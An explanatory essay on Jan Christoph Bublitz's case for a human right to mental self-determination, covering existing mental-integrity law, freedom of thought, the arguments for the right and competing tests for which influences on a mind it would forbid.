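# Jan Christoph Bublitz on the right to psychological integrity and mental self-determination

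## The 2020 chapter and the protection the mind already has

The right to mental self-determination is a proposed human right that would protect people's minds from interference by others, much as the right to bodily integrity protects their bodies. Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg who works on criminal law, human rights and the law's treatment of the mind, has argued for it since at least 2011. His university staff page, *Dr. Jan Christoph Bublitz*, lists a German article from that year whose title goes from the offence of bodily injury to a basic right of mental self-determination.

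Bublitz returned to the subject in *The Nascent Right to Psychological Integrity and Mental Self-Determination* (2020), a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of New Human Rights*. He argues that a human right protecting the mind is slowly emerging and that the law ought to recognise it. He thinks a rough definition of the mind may be enough for legal purposes. It covers all conscious and non-conscious mental states, events and processes, from beliefs to moods, together with the psychological mechanisms behind them. The right would let people "self-determine what is in and on one's mind", a phrase of his that the legal scholar Sabine Michalowski quotes in *Critical Reflections on the Need for a Right to Mental Self-Determination* (2020), her reply in the same handbook.

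To call a right "emerging" is to claim that present law already contains part of it. That claim depends largely on how much of the mind, under this broad definition, existing rights cover and how firmly they protect it.

### Infringement and violation

Human rights law limits even minor physical intrusions by the state. When police swab the inside of a suspect's cheek without his consent, the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), counts this as an interference with the right to respect for private life. The court does so even though the swab is, in its view, a very short act that usually causes no injury or suffering, as Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen report in *The Right to Personal Integrity* (2025).

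Such an interference infringes the right, but violates it only if the state cannot justify the interference. To justify it, the state must point to a law that people could find and whose effects they could foresee, show a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and keep the interference proportionate to that aim, which means that a more serious interference needs stronger reasons.

Rights that allow this second step are called qualified. Absolute rights do not allow it. No purpose justifies torture, for example, so every infringement of the right against torture is a violation. This difference affects how broadly a right for the mind can be defined. Judges can define a qualified right broadly because the justification stage will still permit useful or harmless interferences. An absolute right has no such stage, so its definition must exclude any interference that should be allowed.

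### Treaties that name mental integrity

Three human rights instruments explicitly recognize a right to mental integrity. Article 5 of the American Convention on Human Rights gives every person a right to respect for physical, mental and moral integrity. Article 3 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union gives everyone a right to respect for physical and mental integrity, and Article 17 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives people with disabilities the same right on an equal basis with others. In *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, a 2025 interview with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, Bublitz traces the idea to the Americas in the 1960s and dates its adoption by the EU to 2000.

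Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, observe that the Charter and the disability convention do not explain what mental integrity consists of, and the American wording is no fuller. Istace (2023), in *Protecting the mental realm*, found no guidance on Article 3 of the Charter in its preparatory works or in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. A network of independent experts read the article broadly enough to cover brainwashing and even strong noise, but its reading does not bind judges.

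The committee that monitors the disability convention went a little further in *X v. Tanzania* (2017). It held that integrity rules out torture and also "a wide range of less grave forms of interference" with body and mind. The treatment in that case was already grave enough to count as torture or inhuman treatment, so the remark about lesser forms remains undeveloped. Istace notes that, apart from this case, Article 17 has mainly served to secure informed consent from people with disabilities.

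### Mental integrity inside other rights

Neither the ECHR nor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a United Nations treaty, mentions mental integrity, but the bodies that interpret them have found that other rights protect it.

Article 7 of the ICCPR absolutely prohibits torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, applies it to acts that cause mental suffering or physical pain. Article 9 protects the security of the person, which the Committee takes to include freedom from injury to the mind. The article can cover a death threat, but the Committee adds that it does not address every risk to mental health. Ligthart and colleagues doubt that it would protect a prisoner whom the state made less aggressive by stimulating his brain through the scalp. The stimulation changes him, perhaps a great deal,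 but the change is hard to call an injury.

Article 17, on privacy, covers less severe interference. In a leading commentary, Nowak and Schabas apply it to blood samples, unwanted medical treatment and even deliberate trivial insults by officials. But this right is qualified, so the Covenant gives its firmest protection only to people who suffer badly and more flexible protection to everyone else.

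Article 3 of the ECHR works much like Article 7 of the Covenant. Treatment must reach a "minimum level of severity", which the Court judges by the treatment's duration, purpose and effects, and sometimes by the victim's age, sex and health. Assault, insults and sleep deprivation in police custody have reached that level. Ligthart and colleagues think implanting electrodes in someone's brain without consent surely would too, but brief and painless stimulation from outside the skull probably would not.

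There may be a way around the requirement of suffering. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom*, a case about corporal punishment, the Court objected that the authorities had treated the applicant as an object in their power, although he had suffered no severe or lasting physical effects. One could say the same of an offender whose character the state alters with electrical stimulation. Ligthart and colleagues take this argument seriously, but they think it is weaker when the stimulation is part of a wider programme of education and therapy that addresses the offender as a person.

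### Article 8 and its two thresholds

Most of the European law on mental integrity falls under Article 8 of the ECHR, the right to respect for private life. The Court has held that the article protects physical and mental integrity, and it uses "psychological" and "moral" integrity as synonyms for mental integrity. In *Bensaid v. United Kingdom* (2001), it called mental health a crucial part of private life and described the preservation of mental stability as an "indispensable precondition" for enjoying that right. The applicant was a man with schizophrenia whom the British government planned to return to Algeria, and the Court found no violation.

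The Court has also applied the right outside health, in cases of bullying at school, well-founded fear of physical abuse and attacks on reputation, such as *Pfeifer v. Austria* (2007). In another case, it found that defamatory statements and sexual photographs in the media had harmed a man's psychological integrity. These claims do not require a psychiatric diagnosis. The person responsible does not have to be an official, because Article 8 also obliges states to protect people's mental integrity in their dealings with one another.

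But Article 8 covers an interference only if it has "sufficiently adverse" effects on the person, which is why the duty to wear a seatbelt falls outside it. Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, points out that the Court has never developed this test. The decided cases depended on illness, fear, humiliation or a damaged reputation, so they leave open whether a mental change without distress counts, such as when someone becomes happier because another person secretly gives her antidepressants, or when her preferences shift after subliminal advertising.

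The Court sets a much lower threshold for the body, where even a minor physical interference engages Article 8 if it is against the person's will. Examples include the cheek swab, a compulsory X-ray for tuberculosis and a prisoner's duty to provide a urine sample. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that the threshold is low because a person loses some control over their body when others handle it without permission, however slight the contact. If that is the reason, it is difficult to see why it should apply only to the body.

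Drugs and brain stimulation would probably count as interferences with bodily integrity, but relying on that right alone would make them too easy to justify. If judges look only at what the current does to the body, they will find some itching and tingling, and a slight interference needs only slight reasons. The state could then justify a large change in someone's personality by the standard for a small irritation of the scalp. This is why Bublitz insists that the mental effects are what matter, and why the unsettled threshold for mental integrity is important.

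### Freedom of thought

Freedom of thought, protected by Article 18 of the ICCPR and Article 9 of the ECHR, looks well suited to protecting the mind. Most authorities treat its inner side as absolute. In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) write that the right forbids forcing people to reveal their thoughts, punishing them for their thoughts, and altering their thoughts impermissibly. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a thought and which ways of altering thoughts are impermissible.

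The Human Rights Committee has described the freedom as covering thought on all matters. The European Court has usually been stricter, requiring views to have a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". In *Salonen v. Finland* (1997) it accepted that the name parents intend to give their child is a thought, but Istace treats that judgment as an exception.

Scholars interpret the right in roughly three ways. On the narrowest reading, which hardly anyone now defends, it protects only thoughts connected with religion. A moderate reading extends it to convictions of great personal importance, such as political or philosophical ones. The broadest reading covers any mental state with content, even the thought of having a cup of coffee. Bublitz defends the broadest reading but does not extend it to emotions, because nothing in the treaties points to a freedom of emotion.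 Empathy, impulse control and the appetite for risk are therefore likely to fall outside the right on all three readings, and these are the very traits a state would want to change in an offender.

The right's absolute character makes it hard to widen further, which would be the obvious remedy. No interference with an absolute right can be justified, so the right forbids whatever falls within it. Malcolm Evans, a scholar of religious liberty, warned in 1997 that a broad reading could prohibit advertising outright. The drafters of the Covenant had also seen the problem and shared the understanding that ordinary persuasion should remain lawful. Courts also oblige witnesses to disclose what they know about a crime, which on a broad reading means forcing them to reveal their thoughts.

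Compulsory psychiatry is the hardest case. British community treatment orders can require a patient to take antipsychotic medication for months, partly to change delusional beliefs. If every belief has absolute protection, this practice is unlawful. Some patient movements accept that conclusion and invoke freedom of thought to demand the abolition of forced treatment. But some patients experience psychosis as a foreign force that has seized them, and for them treatment may restore freedom.

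Bublitz's own solution is a rule with narrow exceptions. An intervention would be permissible only if the person is not competent to decide on it, if it aims to repair substantial deficits in thinking, and if it serves the person's medical interest. No less invasive means may be available, and the benefits must outweigh the setbacks. The intervention must not primarily pursue other goals of government or imprint moral or political values. These conditions would allow some forced treatment while ruling out most uses of neurotechnology to solve or prevent crimes. They also reintroduce some of the weighing of benefits against setbacks that an absolute right was supposed to exclude.

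Another option is to reserve freedom of thought for serious interferences with significant mental states and leave the rest to the qualified right to mental integrity. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues compare this with how the ban on torture ranks above the ordinary protection of the body. Political preferences and sexual orientation might then receive absolute protection, while a preference in socks would not. The plan is sensible, but it requires both rights to be well defined, and neither is yet. Judges have almost always applied freedom of thought to outward conduct, so they have hardly begun to define what it protects in the mind.

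### Criminal and tort law

Human rights mainly bind states. When one private person interferes with another's mind, the victim has to rely on domestic criminal law or on tort law, which governs compensation for wrongs. Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in 2014 that these branches protect bodies and brains systematically but minds only piecemeal. Many legal systems award damages for mental harm only if it involves "nervous shock" or some physical symptom. A European model code of the time counted an injury to mental health only if it amounted to a medical condition. The American tort of emotional distress went furthest, but Bublitz and Merkel could find no country where tort law dealt with mental manipulation as such.

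A subliminal image, one of their examples, causes neither bodily injury nor a recognised illness, so legal tests based on those harms don't cover it. As Douglas and Forsberg (2021) explain, doctors need a patient's valid consent out of respect for bodily integrity, and Bublitz and Merkel want the law to recognise an analogous right for the mind.

The gap still seems to exist, though the 2014 account now looks somewhat too stark. Shen's *Mind, Body, and the Criminal Law* likewise describes US criminal law as punishing bodily injury but not purely mental injury. But France already had an offence of fraudulently abusing a person's ignorance or weakness, and the EU's AI Act has since banned some manipulative AI systems. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), Bublitz acknowledged that various legal norms protect people from undue influence, but suspected that this protection is unsystematic and has loopholes.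 In the UOC interview three years later, he still thought that lawmakers might need to create new criminal offences for severe interference with the mind. The claim that legal protection is patchy is easier to defend across many countries than the claim that there is none.

### The gaps, and who names them

Bublitz names these:

- No treaty contains an explicit right to mental self-determination, and the rights that cover parts of it leave some interferences unprotected.
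- The law has no settled criteria for separating the everyday ways in which people disappoint, anger or frighten one another from the impermissible ones. He calls this the key challenge for a right to mental integrity.
- Domestic law deals unevenly with manipulation and may lack offences for the worst interferences.

Other scholars add these:

- Istace argues that the established core of mental integrity, which is mental health and freedom from psychological harm, does not directly protect people's control over their own thinking.
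- Privacy law may not cover information about passing mental states, such as a viewer's emotional reaction to an advertisement, because Istace doubts that courts would see an important private interest in it.
- The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones considers freedom of thought too underdeveloped to guard mental autonomy at all.

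## What the right to mental self-determination contains and how it is justified

Bublitz proposes to close these gaps with a separate right to decide what is in and on one's mind. It would consist of "claims against others to not-interfere with minds of right holders", as Michalowski quotes him in *Critical Reflections on the Need for a Right to Mental Self-Determination*. Others can interfere by "factually altering minds" or by imposing legal duties that concern minds.

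"On" and "in" seem to cover different things. In ordinary English, what is on someone's mind is whatever she is thinking or worrying about at the moment. What is in her mind includes much that she is not thinking about, such as memories, tastes and habits of reasoning, and on Bublitz's broad definition even psychological mechanisms she could never observe. Guards who play slogans into a prisoner's cell all night control what is on his mind. If they give him a drug that slowly makes him docile, they change what is in his mind, and he may never notice the change.

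"Claims" is a technical term from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who distinguished several things that people loosely call rights. A person has a claim when somebody else owes her a duty, but only a privilege when she is free to do something and nobody has a duty to let her do it. Two people who spot a coin on the pavement are both free to pick it up, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. Rainey (2023), in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, argues that mental integrity and cognitive liberty are best understood as privileges, that legal protection suits privileges badly, and that neither can therefore be a new human right. Bublitz's definition assumes claims instead, so his arguments for the right have to show that other people owe the corresponding duties.

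In one of Bublitz and Merkel's examples of interference by factual alteration, a restaurant spikes its customers' drinks with a substance that increases appetite, and the customers notice only that they are hungry. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) repeat the example in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*.

The other form imposes a legal duty about the mind without directly altering anyone's mind, as a state would do if it made holding a certain belief a crime. The legal scholar Mendlow argues that punishing mere thought is unjust in itself. The argument combines a right against direct and forcible manipulation of the mind with the principle that the state may punish only what it may prevent by force. Mendlow reasons that if the state may not forcibly manipulate someone's mind to stop a thought, it may not punish her for having it.

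A legal duty can also stop people from altering their own minds. Suppose a court makes an assault victim wait until she has testified to take a drug that dulls traumatic memories. The court hasn't intervened in her mind directly, but it has restricted her control over her memories.

### Freedom from interference and freedom to change oneself

The court's order would restrict the freedom to alter one's own mental states, which scholars call the positive dimension of the right. The negative dimension is freedom from interference by others. Istace, citing the 2020 chapter, describes the positive dimension as people's freedom to have their minds interfered with by whatever means they choose.

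Bublitz's 2013 account of cognitive liberty also included an obligation to promote it, according to *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017). The definition that Michalowski quotes covers only non-interference. By itself, it would forbid the state to confiscate someone's antidepressants but would not require the state to pay for them.

Forced treatment of offenders is the standard example of the negative dimension. *The various faces of vulnerability* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2023) discusses drugs that lower the libido of some sexual offenders, antidepressants that might reduce impulsive aggression, and a study in which weak electrical stimulation through the scalp reduced self-reported aggression among forensic patients or prisoners. Without valid consent, such treatment would probably infringe cognitive liberty and several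 established rights.

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas argued in 2014 that because the state may lock offenders up without consent, it might in principle be allowed to medicate them without consent too. Kirchmair (2019), in *Objections to Coercive Neurocorrectives for Criminal Offenders*, replies that this argument treats rehabilitation as the only purpose of punishment, which no legal system in Kirchmair's survey does, and that forced treatment would breach the absolute ban on inhuman or degrading treatment. Kirchmair also quotes Bublitz, who finds it "anything but clear" that rehabilitation justifies severe interference with offenders' rights.

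A person can exercise the positive dimension by choosing to use the same drug or device, for example by taking a stimulant to concentrate or buying a portable brain stimulator sold for home use. If the positive dimension is part of the right, a ban on either would need a justification.

The two dimensions can conflict when the state offers a prisoner early release in return for treatment. The offer puts pressure on him, but a ban on such offers could deny him a treatment he wants. In *Juhnke v. Turkey*, a case about a gynaecological examination in detention, the European Court of Human Rights doubted that the applicant had consented freely, because the authorities had complete control over her. Ligthart and colleagues accept that prisoners are vulnerable in this way. But many prisoners also have psychiatric disorders or brain injuries, and treatment may make them less vulnerable, so concern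 about their vulnerability can also support offering it.

### Neighbouring rights

Mental integrity roughly coincides with the negative dimension. It protects people from others and leaves open what they may do to themselves. But scholars don't use the term consistently. Ligthart notes that some define it as control or mastery over one's own mental states, which brings it close to Bublitz and Merkel's idea of self-determination. Under Ienca and Andorno's narrower definition, an action threatens mental integrity only if it directly manipulates neural signals, lacks the person's consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. Secretly giving someone antidepressants that made them happier might not meet the last condition, but it would still count as interference under Bublitz's definition, which does not mention harm.

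Freedom of thought differs mainly in strength, because most authorities treat its inner side as absolute. It is less settled whether it also differs in subject matter. Bublitz and Merkel argued in 2014 that "thought" must be read broadly enough to include emotional states, although Bublitz has elsewhere left emotions out. They presented mental self-determination as an additional right alongside freedom of thought. This right is presumably not absolute, so it could cover moods and impulses and still allow the state to justify some interferences. The 2026 article *Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design* instead makes freedom of thought the broad foundation and treats mental integrity and mental self-determination as dimensions of a more general "cognitive autonomy".

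Mental privacy concerns access to the mind, while mental self-determination concerns changes to it. In one experiment that Ienca and Andorno describe, participants secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers, and researchers could tell from their brain activity which they had chosen, with 70% accuracy. Because reading the intention did not change it, doing so without permission would have infringed the participants' mental privacy but probably not their mental self-determination. A court order to enter the scanner is harder to classify, because it imposes a legal duty that arguably concerns the mind.

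### The argument from coherence

Bublitz and Merkel's most distinctive argument is that liberal legal systems are committed to this right already. It runs as follows:

1. Liberal law treats people as the authors of their decisions, and of the preferences behind them, and holds them responsible on that basis.
2. A legal order that treats people this way must protect their power over their own minds, or it contradicts itself.
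3. Liberal legal orders are therefore already committed to a right to mental self-determination.

On this view, a legislature or court that recognised the right would be acknowledging something the law already presupposes. Douglas and Forsberg call this a legal rationale, which would matter to a court deciding a case, whereas a moral rationale would matter to a policymaker who is free to recognise the right or not.

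Bublitz and Merkel use the example of subliminal images to illustrate the contradiction they see. Suppose an online shop uses such images, and a customer buys a coat she would otherwise have ignored. Contract law treats the purchase as her own decision and makes her pay. If the law also allows the shop to create her desire this way, it holds her to a choice without protecting the process by which she made it.

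The first premise describes the law fairly well, but people control their minds less than the law assumes, as Bublitz and Merkel concede. This makes their conclusion less secure without defeating the argument, because two legal rules can conflict even if one of them rests on an exaggeration. If responsibility is partly a fiction, though, a legislator could reasonably want to correct the fiction before basing a human right on it.

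The second premise is more doubtful, because the law could also remove the contradiction by holding people less responsible. It could cancel the sale of the coat or excuse a manipulated defendant, much as it already releases people from contracts they signed under threat. Consistency alone is therefore no reason to prefer prevention to excuses.

Bublitz and Merkel could reply that excusing a decision afterwards comes too late. The customer gets her money back but may keep the planted desire, and a legal system that excused every influenced decision would treat adults as patients. This reply seems largely right, but it depends on the value of being in charge of one's own mind, so the argument is no longer only about coherence.

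The argument also justifies only part of the right. Bublitz's definition of the mind includes moods, but the law holds people responsible mainly for what they do. If someone secretly gives a woman a drug that cheers her up for an afternoon, and she does nothing legally relevant in that time, the law has not held her responsible for anything, so there is no contradiction to remove.

The argument supports the positive dimension even less. A state can hold adults responsible for their decisions and forbid them to take LSD without obvious inconsistency. Some drugs weaken self-control, and a legal order that relies on self-control has a reason to restrict them. The argument does support the positive dimension in one case. If a state punishes a man for acting on violent impulses and also bars him from a treatment that would help him control them, it seems to be working against itself. This would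 justify a freedom to restore self-control, which is much narrower than a freedom to change one's mind by any means.

Ienca and Andorno make a related argument. They quote Wrye Sententia, an early advocate of cognitive liberty, who called control over one's own consciousness "the necessary substrate for just about every other freedom", and infer that cognitive liberty cannot be reduced to existing rights. This inference needs more support, because if free speech and free choice depend on a functioning mind, the rights that protect them might already protect the mind to that extent.

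### Owning one's mind

Bublitz and Merkel's other argument starts from self-ownership. Libertarians, following John Locke, hold that people own their bodies. Bublitz and Merkel think the mind makes a person who she is even more than her body does, so anyone who accepts ownership of the body has a compelling reason to accept ownership of the mind.

This is also an argument from consistency, but it is aimed at people who hold a particular moral view, and they can escape it by rejecting that view. English law offers some support for doing so. Douglas and Forsberg note that it traditionally recognised no property in the human body, with exceptions such as body parts on which someone had lawfully exercised work and skill, though a later Court of Appeal decision extended property rights to a man's own sperm.

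Bublitz and Merkel themselves find the concept of self-ownership not fully satisfactory because it sounds so much like property in material things, though they think their argument holds despite this. Their worry is reasonable, since owners can usually sell what they own permanently, and it would be odd to defend a right to mental self-determination with a concept that suggests people could sell their minds to an employer.

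Personal sovereignty may be a better concept than ownership because it doesn't suggest something that can be sold. It gives a person authority over herself somewhat as a state has authority over its territory. Either concept supports the positive dimension of the right, which the coherence argument mostly fails to do, because an owner may normally alter her property and a sovereign may change her own laws, as long as they respect the rights of others.

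### Intuitions, consistency and technology

Douglas and Forsberg group the moral arguments they find in this literature into three rationales. They defend only the negative dimension, a right against interference. They take no position on whether the rationales ultimately succeed, and say they are "not at all convinced" that the rationales do.

The appeal to intuition begins with Bublitz and Merkel, who imagine governments that can painlessly change beliefs and desires with neurotechnology. They write that governments obviously should not be allowed to do this, so there must be a right against it. Douglas and Forsberg think this inference is too quick, because one could also forbid such interventions simply because they usually do more harm than good. They try to isolate the wrong by comparing two cases. In the first, a barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down and slips a mild,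 fast-acting antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the second, he looks wheezy, and she slips in a mild asthma drug that helps him breathe. Both drugs enter the body in the same way, and both help. Douglas and Forsberg find the antidepressant more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way, and a duty not to interfere with minds would explain why.

The comparison may not isolate the mind as well as it seems to. Unlike wheezing, sadness is something the customer may have a good reason for, so part of what offends us could be the barista's presumption that it is a malfunction. Douglas and Forsberg's examples of brainwashing isolate the mind better. Hypnotising someone against his will seems wrong, and no injury to the body explains why. Even so, these cases establish at most a moral duty, and Douglas and Forsberg take for granted that the law may enforce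 it through a right.

Philosophers are still developing this line of argument. Douglas, Forsberg and Savulescu (2026) devote a chapter to it in *An Intuitive Argument for a Moral Right Against Mental Interference*. In his book *Protecting Minds*, published the same year, Douglas combines intuitions about cases with an argument from self-ownership. He counts physical interventions in the brain without consent as the most obvious infringements. This need not contradict his earlier view that the state might sometimes medicate offenders without their consent, since an infringement can be justified.

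The appeal to justificatory consistency generalises the argument from self-ownership. Douglas and Forsberg suggest that whatever justifies a right to bodily integrity probably also supports a right to mental integrity. If the justification is self-ownership or personal sovereignty, it extends to the mind because the mind is at least as close to the self as the body is. If the justification is autonomy, understood as control over one's own life, it also extends to the mind because hypnosis without consent threatens autonomy as badly as most physical intrusions do.

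The analogy with the body is the strongest of the three rationales, because hardly anyone wants to give up the right to bodily integrity. It also explains why the right to mental self-determination need not depend on harm. Douglas and Forsberg imagine an intruder who injects a sleeping person with a tiny amount of sterile saline. The injection has no noticeable effect, but he has still wronged her, and not only by entering her bedroom. If a harmless injection can infringe a right over the body, a harmless change of mood could infringe a right over the mind. But other considerations can outweigh the support this analogy gives. One is that people can mostly avoid touching one another's bodies, but can hardly talk without affecting one another's minds.

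The appeal to technological development serves mainly as a reply to people who think the right unnecessary or unworkable, rather than as an independent reason for it. Some of them thought that nobody could reach the mind anyway, including a delegate who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s and considered it pointless to proclaim a freedom for something inaccessible. Bublitz and Merkel accept that this view may have been reasonable then, but they think neurotechnology has made it untenable.

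Others object that bodily integrity already covers most of the serious cases, since drugs and implants have to enter the body. Douglas and Forsberg answer with the example of a housemate who is training as a neuroscientist. She notices that you have a sore leg, creeps into your room at night and, without touching you, holds magnets just above your scalp, which reduces the pain for several days. Optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons that scientists have usually modified genetically, could raise the same problem if the light passed through the skull. Such cases are rare at present, so the example is better evidence of a possible gap in the law than of an urgent one.

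Another objection is that courts cannot reliably detect changes in mental states. Bublitz and Merkel hope that neuroscience will make such changes observable from outside. Courts already recognise some of them without brain scans. In England, a psychiatric injury can count as actual bodily harm if medical experts confirm it, although fear, distress or panic alone do not. Subtler changes would be much harder to prove. Better imaging would solve only part of the problem, because a scan might show that someone's brain had changed but not who changed it, and brains change whenever people learn something.

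## Which influences on a mind the right would forbid

People constantly change one another's minds, usually without asking, as when parents frighten their children away from busy roads or friends bring bad news. A right that prohibited every such influence would prohibit most of social life, so Bublitz needs a way to distinguish permissible influences from impermissible ones. In his 2024 article *Neurotechnologies and Human Rights*, which Ligthart and colleagues quote, he calls for a "taxonomy" that would do this.

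Bublitz's own work suggests that an influence might be impermissible either because it bypasses a person's control over her own mind or because its effects on her are serious enough. He defends the control criterion in a 2020 chapter on interventions into other minds. The seriousness criterion comes from the 2024 article on mental integrity under existing human rights, and he may not have intended the two as parts of a single test.

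### Control and the route into the mind

In *Why Means Matter*, his chapter on interventions, Bublitz says the right forbids only interferences that undermine mental self-determination more than is "reasonable in a highly cooperative, interactive, and communicative society". He argues that interventions that bypass mental control exceed this limit.

He identifies such interventions mainly by their route into the mind. An indirect intervention reaches a person through her senses, and its effect depends on how she processes what she perceives. A threat, for example, frightens her because she understands it. A direct intervention reaches the brain some other way and works by physical or chemical means. A drug dissolved in a glass of wine is direct even though she tastes the wine, because the drug would have the same effect if she tasted nothing.

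How an influence reaches the mind matters to Bublitz because it affects how far people can resist it. Someone who hears an argument can question it or stop listening. Someone who doesn't know she has taken a drug can't resist it in these ways, and even if she knows, she can't reason away its effects. Subliminal images are a difficult case because they enter through the eyes, which makes them indirect, but a viewer who doesn't notice them can't reflect on them.

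Bublitz also objects that direct interventions misappropriate the brain's mechanisms. This objection is harder to assess, because a clever advertisement also uses mechanisms in the viewer's brain for someone else's purposes.

Bublitz concludes that the law should prohibit direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and presume that indirect ones are permissible, especially when they are exercises of free speech. He calls this a normative dualism, meaning that the law would treat the two kinds of intervention differently without assuming that mind and brain are separate.

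Several philosophers doubt that the difference between direct and indirect interventions matters so much. According to Ligthart, Neil Levy argues that indirect interventions often bypass people's psychological capacities too, and that they cause far more injustice, harm and inequality overall than direct ones. Jesper Ryberg, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, accepts that people can sometimes control indirect influences but says that "quite often" they cannot. Douglas questioned in 2018 whether an intervention interferes with the mind more objectionably just because it avoids the senses.

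Levy's point about overall harm is the easiest to answer. It may give lawmakers reason to worry more about advertising than about brain stimulation, but a woman whose drink was spiked has the same complaint however much harm advertising does. The point about control is more damaging. Bublitz claims only that direct interventions *regularly* bypass control, and a legal rule can tolerate some exceptions. But if Ryberg is right that the exceptions are common, the presumption would permit much influence that people cannot control.

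Free speech is the best remaining reason for the presumption. People have a right to address one another but not to drug one another, so the law can be more lenient towards speech than towards drugs, even when listeners control their reactions poorly. This gives little reason for leniency towards subliminal images, which hardly communicate anything a viewer could consider.

Ligthart leaves the moral dispute open but raises a legal objection to limiting the right to direct interventions. Human rights law already protects people from some indirect interferences, such as threats and defamation, and the standard examples of violating freedom of thought include indoctrination and re-education camps. A right that covered only direct interventions would protect people less than the law does now. This objection applies only partly to Bublitz, because he merely presumes that indirect interventions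 are permissible.

Ligthart would consider directness later, when a court asks whether an interference is justified. Surgery without consent needs stronger reasons than a needle prick. Similarly, an intervention that leaves a person little control over its mental effects needs stronger reasons than one that leaves her more. This seems a better stage at which to consider directness, because a judge can then take account of how much control a particular person had.

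Some scholars think intention matters as well. Prison also affects the mind, and Ligthart and colleagues cite studies in which prisoners' neuropsychological capacities declined after three to four months. Birks and Buyx suggest that brain stimulation with equally bad effects could still be more objectionable, because the state intends the mental effects of stimulation but only foresees those of prison.

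Ligthart doubts that the legal right should depend on whether an effect is intended. If it covered only intended effects, it would not protect a patient who became depressed as a side effect of compulsory drugs to lower his libido. To justify an interference, the state must also show that it pursues a legitimate aim, so justified interferences are normally intentional.

### How serious the effects must be

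In the 2024 article, Bublitz defines interferences with mental integrity as actions that "detrimentally affect the mind" above a threshold of seriousness. They include causing pain, mental injury and other undesirable changes. They also include "improvements" imposed without consent, such as coercive psychiatric treatment or coercive cognitive enhancement. "Detrimentally" must therefore cover more than leaving a person worse off. It seems to include changing her in ways she has not chosen, which brings back the idea of control.

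The definition fits his reading of present law. According to Ligthart and colleagues, he observed in his 2020 chapter on the nascent right that Article 8 of the ECHR also covers interferences that do not damage mental health, as the defamation cases show.

Douglas and Forsberg propose a similar threshold and explain it by analogy with the body. If someone waves a hand near your arm and makes the hairs on your arm quiver, he has affected your body without infringing your right to bodily integrity. They leave open how significant a mental effect must be. Douglas has since suggested that the answer may depend on how many mental states an interference affects, how central those states are and how much they change. On this view, changing a man's taste in biscuits would matter less than making him indifferent to his children.

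Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel argue that some definitions of mental integrity make violations so common that they trivialise the harms the right is meant to address. Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, interprets their objection as partly a claim that the right would demand too much, because people generally have no duty to avoid influencing one another's minds.

The threshold is also vague, but Ligthart points out that human rights law relies on vague terms throughout. Judges apply the right to "private life" without an exhaustive definition, and they have lowered the threshold of severity for ill-treatment to cover cases the drafters of the ECHR would not have had in mind.

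Ligthart gives several replies to the worry that the right is too broad. Human rights mostly bind states, so they don't typically apply when friends upset each other. People also consent, at least implicitly, to much of the influence on them when they read the news or go to a crowded pub. And a qualified right can be broad without forbidding much. For example, the German constitutional right to develop one's personality freely includes feeding pigeons in the park, but the state may restrict it for good reasons.

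The point about qualified rights is the strongest. The point about states is weaker than it looks, because Article 8 also obliges states to protect people's mental integrity from one another. Consent covers only some everyday influences, since a man who goes to a pub has not agreed to be humiliated there. Ligthart and colleagues accept that persuasion might infringe the right if it continues after a person asks for it to stop, and that repeated pop-up advertisements might too.

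Judges would therefore have to decide both whether an effect is significant and whether it is justified. Ligthart accepts that this gives them a lot of discretion, and relies on absolute rights, such as the ban on torture, to limit it in the worst cases.

### Rival tests on three cases

Ienca and Andorno's test is much narrower, because it requires harm and direct manipulation of neural signals as well as a lack of consent. Their examples include malicious hacking of brain devices and the use of brain-computer interfaces to enhance soldiers. As Ligthart complains, they do not explain how much harm they require, or why a harmless manipulation should fall outside the right.

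Ligthart's own proposal, the "significant mental interference" view, is that the right covers any significant interference without consent, whether or not it is direct or harmful. Directness and harm then help to determine how good the justification must be.

Douglas takes a different approach in *Protecting Minds*. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's announcement of the book, *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the right protects people against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration. If a traveller becomes annoyed when she hears that her train is cancelled, her annoyance is sensitive to reasons, because it would probably fade if she learned that the train was running after all. A drug that irritated her would work whether or not the train was running.

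The table applies these tests to three cases. "Covered" means the influence would infringe the right, although the state might still be able to justify it. Ligthart discusses versions of the remark and the covert stimulation, but most of the other verdicts are inferences from the wording of the tests.

| Test | A cruel but sincere remark | An appetite stimulant hidden in food | Covert brain stimulation that makes someone happier |
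|---|---|---|---|
| Bublitz's control criterion | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Seriousness, as in Bublitz's 2024 article and Ligthart | Covered if the effect is serious and she has not consented | Doubtful | Covered unless the change is trivial |
| Ienca and Andorno | Not covered | Covered only if it causes harm | Covered only if it causes harm |
| Douglas | Probably not covered | Covered if the change is significant | Covered if the change is significant |

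Zohny and colleagues, whom Ligthart cites, imagine someone whose loved one sincerely tells her that she is a disappointment. The words may devastate her, but hardly anyone thinks she has a right not to hear them. To reach the right answer here, a test based on seriousness alone has to rely on implied consent or on the speaker's freedom of expression.

Douglas's test explains this more directly. She learns from the remark something true about how a person she loves regards her, and her distress is a response to that. The same result is harder to reach with the control criterion, because she can reject the speaker's opinion of her but cannot simply decide not to be hurt by it.

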